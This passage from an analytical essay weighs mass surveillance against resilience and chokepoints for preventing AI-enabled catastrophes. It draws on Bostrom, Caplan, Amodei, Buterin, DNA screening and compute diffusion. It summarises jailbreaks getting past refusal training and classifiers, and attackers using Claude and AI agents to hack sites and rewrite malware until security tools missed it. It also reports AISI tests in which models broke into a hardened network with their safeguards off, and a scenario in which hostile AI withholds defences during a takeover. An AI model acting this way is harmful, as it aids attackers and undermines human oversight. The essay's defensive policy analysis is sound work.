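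That was a reasonable judgement about cameras. But Caplan made an exception for technology that could reveal what people privately think, such as brain scans used to keep sceptics out of the party. The AI that Amodei describes would do much the same, since it would infer disagreement that people had never expressed. It wouldn't have to be very accurate, because a regime with twenty senior posts to fill and thousands of candidates could reject everybody with a doubtful score. Rejecting many loyal people by mistake would do it little harm. Ambitious sceptics would presumably learn to fake loyalty, and nobody knows how well AI would detect them.

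Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* suggests that AI is an exception. Surveillance and censorship can make an economy less innovative overall, but they also produce data that help improve AI, which in turn improves the surveillance.

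Caplan regards world government as the most dangerous political development because a totalitarian one would have no rivals to fall behind. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's remedy, which needs a global authority strong enough to make every country watch its citizens. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but he worried that it might later turn totalitarian, with no free country left to show people an alternative.

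Other critics of Bostrom argue that a government with the power to prevent catastrophes might not use it for that. States often fail to solve much easier problems within their own borders. Many subsidise fossil fuels and inefficient farming, because the few who benefit lobby harder than the many who pay. Groups like these would gain enormously from influencing a world authority that could watch everybody and forbid any technology. The critics also expect such an authority to seek new weapons to stay in control. That seems more speculative, since a state with no foreign rivals would need them less, but Bostrom himself suggests that the authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away.

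Caplan recommends "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government" for new technologies in general. This seems sensible for genetics, brain research and longer lifespans, which he mainly had in mind, but much less convincing for a technology that would let an individual kill millions of people. Caplan concedes that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows how often people overestimate the need for drastic measures.

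### Weighing catastrophe against autocracy

Both sides can agree that both dangers are real, so much of the disagreement is about how large they are. A simple model helps here. Suppose that a surveillance system lowers the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe this century by *c* percentage points, and raises the chance of an entrenched autocracy by *a* points. Let *r* be how bad the autocracy would be compared with the catastrophe, so that *r* = 2 means twice as bad. The system is worth having if

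*c* > *r* × *a*

This example uses Bostrom's figure of 8,000 people who would destroy civilisation if they could, but its other starting numbers are invented. It assumes that without surveillance there is a 10% chance that these people get weapons good enough to succeed. It also assumes, as in the earlier calculation about halving their number, that the number of attacks needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. A system that stopped half of the plotters would then remove only about 8% of the risk, lowering it from 10% to about 9.2%. Halving the risk would require stopping about 99% of them, leaving 89 at large. Removing nine-tenths of the risk would require stopping all but two or three.

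| Plotters stopped | Fall in chance of catastrophe (points) | Rise in chance of autocracy (points) | If both are equally bad | If autocracy is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8 | 3 | Not worth having | Not worth having |
| About 99% | 5 | 3 | Worth having | Not worth having |
| All but two or three people | 9 | 3 | Worth having | Worth having |

The three-point rise in the chance of autocracy used in every row is probably too low for the last system, which would have to watch people far more closely than the others. If the rise were five points, that system would no longer be worth having in the right-hand column.

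The first row should worry a government most, because the people who run such a system may gain nearly as much power as they would from a better one. But the row understates the value of ordinary police work, because the model counts only disasters that bring down civilisation. If each attack would kill a few thousand people, stopping half of the attackers would save roughly half of the victims.

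People also disagree about *r*. Caplan notes that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after about three years of Khmer Rouge rule, so at least one regime has passed Bostrom's threshold of 15% dead within its own country. He wonders whether totalitarianism that never ended would be worse than extinction. But he distinguishes totalitarian states from merely authoritarian ones, which are far more common and often give their citizens a reasonable standard of living. Someone who expected surveillance to lead to authoritarianism rather than totalitarianism might set *r* at a quarter. Even the system that stops half of the plotters would then be just worth having, by 0.8 to 0.75.

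Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raised it to 25% if the number drops to one. He admitted that these were guesses, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

If his figures are right, a surveillance plan that needed a single world state would raise the risk from 5% to 25%. With *r* = 1, the plan would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points over the same period. A plan that relied on treaties between existing countries could be worthwhile with a much smaller cut, but countries could evade it more easily.

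### If a catastrophe brings the autocracy

In the model so far, catastrophe and autocracy are unrelated, which favours the opponents of surveillance. But a country that had just lost several cities would probably accept emergency rule, and it might never get its old freedoms back. If so, people who fear autocracy also have a reason to want attacks prevented. Bostrom's argument for building a system before the crisis relies on a similar idea.

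Let *q* be the chance that a catastrophe leads to an entrenched autocracy. Preventing *c* points of catastrophe then also prevents *q* × *c* points of autocracy, and the test becomes

*c* × (1 + *q* × *r*) > *r* × *a*

If autocracy is twice as bad as catastrophe, the system that stops 99% of plotters fails in the table, by 5 to 6. But if half of all catastrophes led to autocracy, the 5 would become 10 and the system would pass easily. It passes whenever *q* is above 10%. If *q* were above 60%, even someone who cared only about avoiding autocracy would have to accept the system, because it would prevent more autocracy than it caused.

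This is a powerful objection to anyone who rejects surveillance only because they fear tyranny, but it works only for systems that stop nearly all attackers. The system that stops half of them still fails by a wide margin, since it would score only 2.4 against 6 even if every catastrophe ended in autocracy.

Opponents of surveillance can also point out that if the system failed to prevent a catastrophe, an emergency government would inherit a ready-made way to watch everyone. Suppose this raises the chance that a catastrophe ends in lasting autocracy from 50% to 90%. Without the system, which stops 99% of plotters, a 10% risk of catastrophe adds 5 percentage points to the risk of autocracy. With it, the remaining 5% risk adds 4.5 points. The system therefore prevents half a point of autocracy risk by this route, compared with 2.5 points in the simpler version. This change alone cancels the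 system's advantage and leaves the two sides of the comparison equal at 6.

Amodei rejects domestic mass surveillance without any such calculation, calling it "entirely illegitimate". He would support new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent AI-powered abuses. He also wants democracies to have powerful AI for defence and intelligence to resist autocracies, and Anthropic supplies AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries. He compares these capabilities to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. A ban on using them against the population would be hardest to uphold just after a major attack, when the agencies would already have the tools and the public would be demanding that they find anyone planning another.

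## The case for protection without mass monitoring

A government would have much less reason to watch everybody if attacks did little damage or if attackers couldn't get what they needed. One strategy is resilience, which means making society harder to hurt, for example by repairing software or cleaning indoor air. Another is to control chokepoints, the few materials, services or suppliers that an attacker must use and that somebody can check without watching the whole population. A company that makes DNA to order is one example.

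Most people who favour one strategy also want some of the other. They disagree mainly about AI itself. Supporters of chokepoints tend to be wary of open-weight models because nobody can block requests made to them. Many supporters of resilience think that leaving AI in the hands of a few companies is itself dangerous.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) starts from a fear much like Amodei's, that AI could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He points to OpenAI, which was then serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Rulers of large empires couldn't pay attention to everything and had to rely on local agents, which left people some practical freedom. Surveillance that collects information and AI that interprets it may remove that limit. A government could, for example, let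 a protest go ahead and then quietly go after the people who took part.

He also ran online polls asking whether people would rather have one organisation monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or have everyone wait ten years. On three platforms, and with three possible monopolists as options, respondents overwhelmingly preferred to wait. People who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency network probably distrust central authority more than most, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

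Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. In *d/acc* (2025), he gives a two-part test for the technologies he wants to speed up. First, they should shift the offence-defence balance towards defence, where the balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb an attack. Second, they should do so without giving more power to a central authority. An air filter in a school passes both parts. A national camera network might help with defence, but it fails the second part because it gives more power to a central authority. A free hacking tool fails the first part, although it does spread power.

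Buterin thinks people can stay free without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as the Swiss did in their mountains. If attack is easy, he expects constant danger until a protector steps in and stays in charge permanently. Email is a small example, though it involves no tyrant. Anyone can in principle run a mail server, but the need to block spam has left a few large providers in control, and newcomers find it very hard to get started.

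He also wants protection that works whoever is in charge. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that giving one organisation all the power for the sake of safety would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". A central authority can also make mistakes that affect everyone else. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

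In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) applies this to AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies get as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use the lead to make their AI safe. Buterin objects that both sides in a typical conflict have good reason to think they are right, so a plan that depends on the good side winning will appeal to everyone. He has only medium confidence in his view. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would instead spread defensive AI tools widely, so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and that he sympathises with companies that release open-weight models.

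In 2026 Buterin began to promote "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that keep people safe without removing their freedom. Live Bitcoin News' *Why Vitalik Says Ethereum Must Build Sanctuary Tech Now* lists some of the tools he admires, including the encrypted messenger Signal, open-source AI that people run on their own computers, and the satellite internet service Starlink. This standard can be hard to apply. Starlink has helped Ukraine stay connected during the war, but one company runs it and can cut users off, so it does badly at preserving their freedom.

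### What the protection would consist of

Much of computer security aims to limit what an attacker can do after getting in. A web browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the code from reading the user's files. Programmers can also use formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The proof covers only the specification, so a thief could still trick an employee into approving a payment. Buterin argues that the more secure the internet becomes, the less governments need to invade people's privacy to chase individual hackers.

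Against disease, he wants air filters and better ventilation, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks and much faster vaccines. He aims for a vaccine that people can make locally, and perhaps take as a nasal spray, within a month of an outbreak's start. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the new virus in the air. Filters already slow its spread, and 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out without mandates.

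An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean indoor air prevents 40% of those infections. Suppose also that 60% of people follow the advice about masks and staying at home, and that each of them infects 80% fewer people. The advice alone then cuts infections by 48%. The table starts with 100 cases. If each round of infection takes five days, six rounds take a month.

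| Protection | People infected by each case | New cases in round 6 | New cases in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 72,900 | 5.9 million |
| Clean air only | 1.8 | 3,400 | 35,700 |
| Masks and staying at home only | 1.56 | 1,400 | 8,500 |
| Both | 0.94 | 67 | 52 |

Neither measure stops the outbreak alone, but the two together do, even though four in ten people ignore the advice. Clean air alone still cuts the number of new cases after a month by about 95%, which gives vaccine makers much more time. Neither measure requires knowing who released the virus or having monitored that person beforehand.

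These measures would not stop a far more contagious germ. If each case normally led to ten others, both measures together would cut that to only about three, and the germ would spread as fast as the one in the table's top row.

Buterin's third kind of protection is cryptography, which lets people prove something without revealing the data behind it. Governments already sign the data in digital passports. A phone can use that signature to produce a "zero-knowledge proof" that its owner is a citizen, and a website can check the proof without identifying the owner. In the 2042 story, thousands of people share readings from their air testers, and similar techniques make it hard to track them through the readings.

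These tools are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's warning that advances in AI could weaken the systems that protect digital money and encrypted messages. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December, American security agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The change would protect new messages, but a spy agency that had stored old ones could still read them if it broke the old encryption.

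### Why restricting AI might leave society brittle

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, although they are less worried than Buterin about superintelligence. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build such models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect governments to need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits.

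They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile even if governments could enforce it. With fewer developers, a handful of companies would gain power over everyone who needed AI. Many hospitals, banks and government offices would rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. Defenders outside the favoured group would have less chance to study the technology and prepare for it. If a dangerous model then leaked, society would have little experience of coping with one.

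Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't tell whether it is helping with an attack. A request for a polite email asking someone to open an attachment could come from an accountant or a thief. The email becomes harmful because of the attachment and the person who receives it, and the model may see neither. They would therefore put most of the defences outside the model, in email filters, web browsers and operating systems, which also stop malicious messages that people wrote without AI.

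This reasoning is most persuasive for software. Someone who maintains a small but widely used program can use an open-weight model to find its flaws, and all its users benefit from the repairs. The reasoning is weaker for biology, because a hospital gains little protection from its neighbours' ability to design viruses. A request for help making a germ more contagious is also much stronger evidence of possible harm than a request for a polite email.

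Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI, and to move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This is one of their main reasons for calm, but it is also a problem for resilience. A hospital has to test new software, train staff and satisfy regulators before using it, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. If capable models spread quickly and institutions adapt slowly, defenders could spend years catching up.

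### Paying for resilience

Markets tend to supply too little protection of this kind. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem, although both want protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones.

Buterin has worked on one possible answer, quadratic funding, which uses a central pot of money to add to small donations. The formula takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds the roots together and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, with $9,900 of it coming from the pot, whereas a single $100 donation gets nothing added. The formula therefore favors projects that many people support, and no official has to choose among them. Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. Somebody also has to fill the pot, and protecting a country's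 buildings would cost far more than donors usually give.

Legal liability could increase spending on security. One of Buterin's proposals would hold people liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it in a catastrophic attack. The owner of a large data centre would then have a strong reason to secure it, and insurers might require them to. Liability would give less incentive to a small business that couldn't pay the damages.

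He is more cautious about making AI companies liable for what their users do. He accepts that companies should bear some responsibility, since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But he would place as much of it as possible on users, because companies afraid of lawsuits might check customers' identities and monitor what they do, even if the law didn't require it.

### Screening DNA orders

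Most laboratories that need a long piece of DNA send the sequence to a specialist company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous germs and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company may also confirm that the customer is a real person at a real institution.

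DNA orders are an attractive chokepoint because screening mostly examines the order itself. Someone who wants the gene for an ordinary laboratory protein has little to explain, and people who never buy DNA have no contact with the system.

Screening of DNA orders has large gaps in practice. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Because the researchers had disguised their orders, the result shows that screening coped poorly with deliberate evasion, but the 36 providers may still have had screening in place. A buyer would also need the skill to turn DNA into a working virus, and few novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues completed even the tasks that stood in for that work.

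Reporting such orders matters almost as much as refusing them. Suppose 36 of the 38 companies improved and now refused such orders, while two did not. An attacker who picked a company at random would have about a 5% chance of success. But if the companies didn't tell anyone about their refusals, the attacker could keep trying other companies and would succeed by the 37th order at the latest. If they reported each refusal to one another and to the police, the attacker's first order would have about a 95% chance of alerting the other companies and the police.

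Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that their DNA no longer closely resembled the sequences screening software checks for, though the proteins might still have worked. The software missed many of them. After the team and the software's makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders fixed this gap within months only because the people who found it wanted to help.

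Governments have been slow to require any of this. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no federal rule required American providers to screen their orders. Under a 2024 White House framework, researchers with federal funding would buy only from companies that screened, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Rules tied to research funding also do little about private buyers, who can use a company that doesn't sell to funded laboratories. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

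Amodei supports compulsory screening of DNA orders as an addition to AI safeguards, not a replacement. Someone making a virus may need DNA from a supplier, so screening can stop an attacker whom an AI company failed to stop. It doesn't help against hacking, because hackers need to buy very little.

### Filters on AI models and checks on computing customers

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", wordings that get around the training. In mid-2025, Anthropic therefore added a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts text into dangerous and harmless. It checks the conversation for help with biological weapons and blocks the answer if it finds any. A jailbreak then has to get past both the main model and the classifier.

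In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a test of such a system. They wrote lists of allowed and forbidden subjects, had an AI produce thousands of examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% with no classifiers to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%.

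By January 2026 the cost was lower. Amodei reports that for some models the filters cost about 5% of what a company spends on answering users, so a company that spent $1 billion a year on answers would pay about $50 million for filters. Companies with many users could save the most by dropping the filters, but their filters also protect against the most people. Amodei wants governments to start by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and he thinks the time for specific laws on biological weapons may be close.

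Even a small error rate affects many people when a company has millions of users. At 0.38%, a million harmless requests would lead to 3,800 extra refusals. Biologists working on vaccines would probably get more than their share, because their questions look most like an attacker's. A company could exempt researchers it had checked, but it would need to know who they were.

Computing power is another chokepoint. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few organisations own that many, so a developer may have to rent them from a cloud company. The cloud company could check who was behind a very large order, where the money came from and what the computers were for. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with hacking.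 The companies would have had to ask every customer for information to find out which were foreign.

Such checks could reveal someone building a dangerous model, but not someone only using one. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to run it on their own hardware. Buterin expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer now will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. If so, checking large purchases would delay the spread of each new ability by a few years at most.

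### Can defenders keep up with a disease?

Amodei's main objection to relying on resilience is that a germ spreads by itself, while people have to organise the defence. In the table's top row, 100 cases grow to nearly 73,000 in a month, before even Buterin's very fast vaccine would be ready. Amodei wants more research on clean air, vaccines and protective equipment, but he expects preventing attacks to remain the main defence until technology changes the balance between attack and defence.

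Some defences don't have to be organised after an attack, which is the best reply to Amodei's comparison of a germ with an emergency response. An air filter already running in an office works as well on a new virus as on an old one, even before anyone knows the new virus exists. His comparison therefore applies much less to protection built into people's surroundings. Nineteenth-century engineers dealt with cholera this way, by cleaning the water supply, and Buterin would like to do the same for air.

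Resilience also copes well with many attackers, whereas a police force that had to stop ten groups would fail if it missed one. If ten groups each released the virus in the table, there would be 1,000 cases at the start instead of 100, but the outbreaks would still shrink with both protections in place.

The same is true of Bostrom's arithmetic, which assumes five equally likely levels of destructiveness. If a defence cut the deaths from every attack by nine-tenths, attacks at the lowest level would kill 100,000 people each instead of a million. It would then take 12,000 such attacks to devastate civilisation, more than his 8,000 potential attackers could carry out. The defence would therefore remove about a fifth of the danger even if no plotters were caught, whereas he expects halving the number of potential attackers to remove 5% or 10%.

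No existing defence works against every kind of attack, though, and air filters can't stop a nuclear bomb. An attacker can also choose a weapon to get around the defences, such as a germ that spreads by touch or one that existing vaccines don't cover. Filters have to be installed before an attack. Fitting them in most of the world's schools, offices and trains would take many years, whereas an AI company can add a classifier to its model in a single update.

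Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that strong AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for the world to build all these defences. In that case, the world would also need to slow down the dangerous technologies.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to Vitalik Buterin's comments on a scenario in which hostile AI systems take over, raises a different problem. It objects that in such a world AI would also be producing the defensive technology, and could fail to deliver whatever would stop the takeover. A milder version applies to human owners. If the models of two or three companies found and repaired most of the world's software flaws, everyone else's safety would depend on those companies, however decentralised the software was.

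### Where chokepoints fail

A chokepoint has to be something that attackers can't get elsewhere. Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery has no chokepoint. DNA synthesis is a good one for now, but it will become less effective if laboratories buy benchtop machines that make long sequences. Hosted AI models are a chokepoint only for abilities that open-weight models lack, and that advantage currently lasts months. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in favour of open-weight models from well over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so a ban on these models would face powerful opponents.

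Buterin thinks this weakness leads to a political danger. In March 2026 he explained his split from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that had raised around $500 million from cryptocurrency he gave it. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute over $500M SHIB* reports that he called safeguards built into AI models and DNA-making tools too fragile to rely on. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy While Defending His $500M* (2026), he also feared that governments enforcing such safeguards might ban open-source AI. A government that relies on safeguards in AI models has to worry about every model without them, and people can remove them from any model they have downloaded.

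Supporters of chokepoints can answer that a barrier needn't be perfect to be useful. Someone who wants to make a virus has to get past the AI company, then the DNA company, and then the difficulties of the laboratory. If each independently stopped 90% of would-be attackers, only one in a thousand would succeed. But the barriers may not be independent, since a person clever enough to deceive one company is more likely than most to deceive the next, and a capable AI model could help with all three. Even if they were, eight of Bostrom's 8,000 people would succeed, which is too many for a weapon that could kill a billion people.

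Chokepoints also turn private companies into monitors. AI companies can run classifiers on every conversation, DNA companies can ask customers about their research, and cloud companies can record who is training models. This gives them information that the police would often need a warrant to get. They can also refuse service without a trial, and the customer may never learn why. One mistaken report could end a researcher's career if it led every DNA company to turn her away.

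What a company does after a refusal greatly affects both privacy and security. If its classifier blocks an answer and the company deletes the conversation, nobody builds a file on the user. But the user can then reword the request or go to another company, as the attacker did with the 38 DNA providers. Keeping and sharing records would make the checks much more effective, but it would also create a list of suspects that governments would want to see. Companies could reduce this problem by sharing only the most serious cases and letting people appeal, or by using structured transparency, but they couldn't remove it without giving up some of the protection.

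Buterin himself would accept one central control on computing if liability rules proved too weak. Manufacturers would fit the chips in large AI data centres with a device that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. In an emergency, any of the three could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% by refusing to sign, ideally for a year or two while people prepared. Ordinary laptops would be exempt.

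The proposal would give three organisations a lot of power, which is surprising from someone so wary of central authority. But the same signature would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one company or exempt a favoured army, and they wouldn't need to know what anyone was using the chips for. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was running large data centres without the device, but that is a much smaller job than watching eight billion people. On Buterin's own estimate of how fast computing improves, the scheme would only provide a temporary delay, and the air filters, vaccines and secure software would have to be ready before it ended.

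## How widely AI spreads the ability to attack

The cost of building an AI model with any given ability keeps falling, so checks on computing power can only delay the spread of dangerous AI. Falling costs also let the richest developers build models with abilities that nobody has had before. AI could therefore give many more people the means to attack while a few companies and governments stay well ahead of them.

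### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) use two trends to explain how AI capabilities spread. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computing. Performance per dollar doubled about every two years for the chips used in machine learning. Algorithms also improve, so a model of a given quality needs less computing. For image classifiers, the requirement halved every nine months. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

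These trends have two effects. Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability each year. Under the performance effect, every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

If language models improved as fast as image classifiers, the two trends together would multiply what a dollar of training buys by about 13 every two years. The table rounds this down to ten and shows three developers that each spend a fixed amount per training run: a large company ($1 billion), a mid-sized firm ($10 million) and a small group ($100,000). Each entry shows what the same training would have cost in year 0. Suppose that, at year-0 prices, training a model that can break into weakly defended networks (ability X) costs $1 billion, and training one that can break into well-defended networks (ability Y) costs $100 billion.

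| Year | Large company | Mid-sized firm | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion (X) | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $100 billion (X and Y) | $1 billion (X) | $10 million |
| 8 | $10 trillion (X and Y) | $100 billion (X and Y) | $1 billion (X) |
| 12 | $1,000 trillion (X and Y) | $10 trillion (X and Y) | $100 billion (X and Y) |

By year 8 the company, the firm and the group can all break into weakly defended networks, so the ability to attack has spread. But the company's training is still worth 100 times the firm's and 10,000 times the group's, and in year 4 only the company had ability Y. Whether this lead protects anybody depends on the attack. A criminal who wants to rob a school with poor security needs only ability X. The company's better model helps the school only if somebody uses it to repair the school's network before the attack.

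Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people the critical period. This is the warning time for defenders. In the table it is eight years for the small group. If each dollar went ten times further every year instead of every two years, the period would be four years. If the two-year rate held but the company raised its spending tenfold every four years, the company would reach ability Y after two years and eight months. The small group would still reach it in year 12, so the warning time would grow to more than nine years.

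The table greatly overstates warning times because it assumes that people can use only models they trained themselves. If the mid-sized firm published its model's weights in year 4, the small group would have ability X four years earlier.

A lead also stops helping where better performance no longer makes a practical difference. Computers became almost perfect at reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and since then a bigger budget has given hardly any advantage at that task. If copying a known germ is similar, the best model would be little better at it than one several years older. A better model might not help defenders either. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that may still not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

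Some dangerous models may also be cheap to build from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. For specialised biological tools like this, the number of people who know how to use them may matter more than the number who can afford to build them.

### Skill and the wish to kill

Amodei points out that people with the skill to kill on a huge scale seldom want to do so, which greatly lowers the expected number of attackers. Suppose that one person in 10,000, or 800,000 people, could make a dangerous germ today, which is surely an overestimate. Bostrom guesses that one in a million people in general would want to destroy civilisation. At that rate, the expected number of attackers among the 800,000 would be 0.8. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to want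 this, it would be 0.08.

Now suppose AI gave the skill to one person in every hundred, regardless of motive. There would be 80 million capable people, about 80 of them attackers. The number of capable people would have risen a hundredfold but the number of attackers a thousandfold, because AI would have removed the years of training that used to filter out many would-be attackers.

The filter has never been perfect. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher for the US Army, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists, yet its anthrax killed nobody. The cult's failure suggests that a disturbed loner would need a great deal of help from an AI model to carry out a successful biological attack. Besides knowledge, he would need laboratory skill and the patience to work unnoticed for months.

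Hacking requires much less of the person, because an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) can do the work as well as explain it. AI will therefore probably weaken the link between skill and motive in hacking first.

### Hackers who already use AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included spies, criminals, students and a political activist.

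The activist, a French speaker apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously unknown weakness in common website software on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The attacks lasted a month and relied on stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the AI and the activity appeared under their names.

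Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In China, a team that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

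A Russian espionage group used AI to check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When they did, AI agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, since building new ones took time and money. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted that burden back onto the defenders.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The cases only partly support this. The Russian spies were already highly capable, and ShinyHunters had carried out several large thefts. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. AI seems to have mostly helped these people attack faster and at a larger scale. The activist is a better example of AI making someone a more sophisticated attacker, but even the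 activist had a custom tool for finding exposed keys.

Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it can't observe what the same people would have achieved without AI. The cases are strong evidence that AI agents now do much of the work in real attacks, but weaker evidence about how many of the attackers would otherwise have failed. They may understate what newer models make possible, because all the hackers used models below Anthropic's strongest. AI also helped people who wanted to monitor others, since the company found attempts to build systems for tracking dissidents.

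### A hardened network, with no defenders

Controlled tests can show what AI can do without a skilled person guiding it. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

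By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the section that held research.

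Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

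The models had only the objective and no instructions for reaching it. They carried out original research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. This matters for the first premise because a person giving such a model the same objective would need very little skill.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

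- OpenAI's safeguards were off.
- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was there to respond to the attack.
- One of Windows' main security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

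The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. Some of these differences could make the test either harder or easier than a real attack, since real companies often have old, forgotten systems that are easier to attack. AISI adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

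The absence of responders is probably the most important limitation. A security team has a long time to notice and cut off a model that works for 15 hours, but many schools, clinics and small firms don't have such a team.

Safeguards also matter. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. But real attempts aren't independent, and repeated attempts may get a user noticed, since OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

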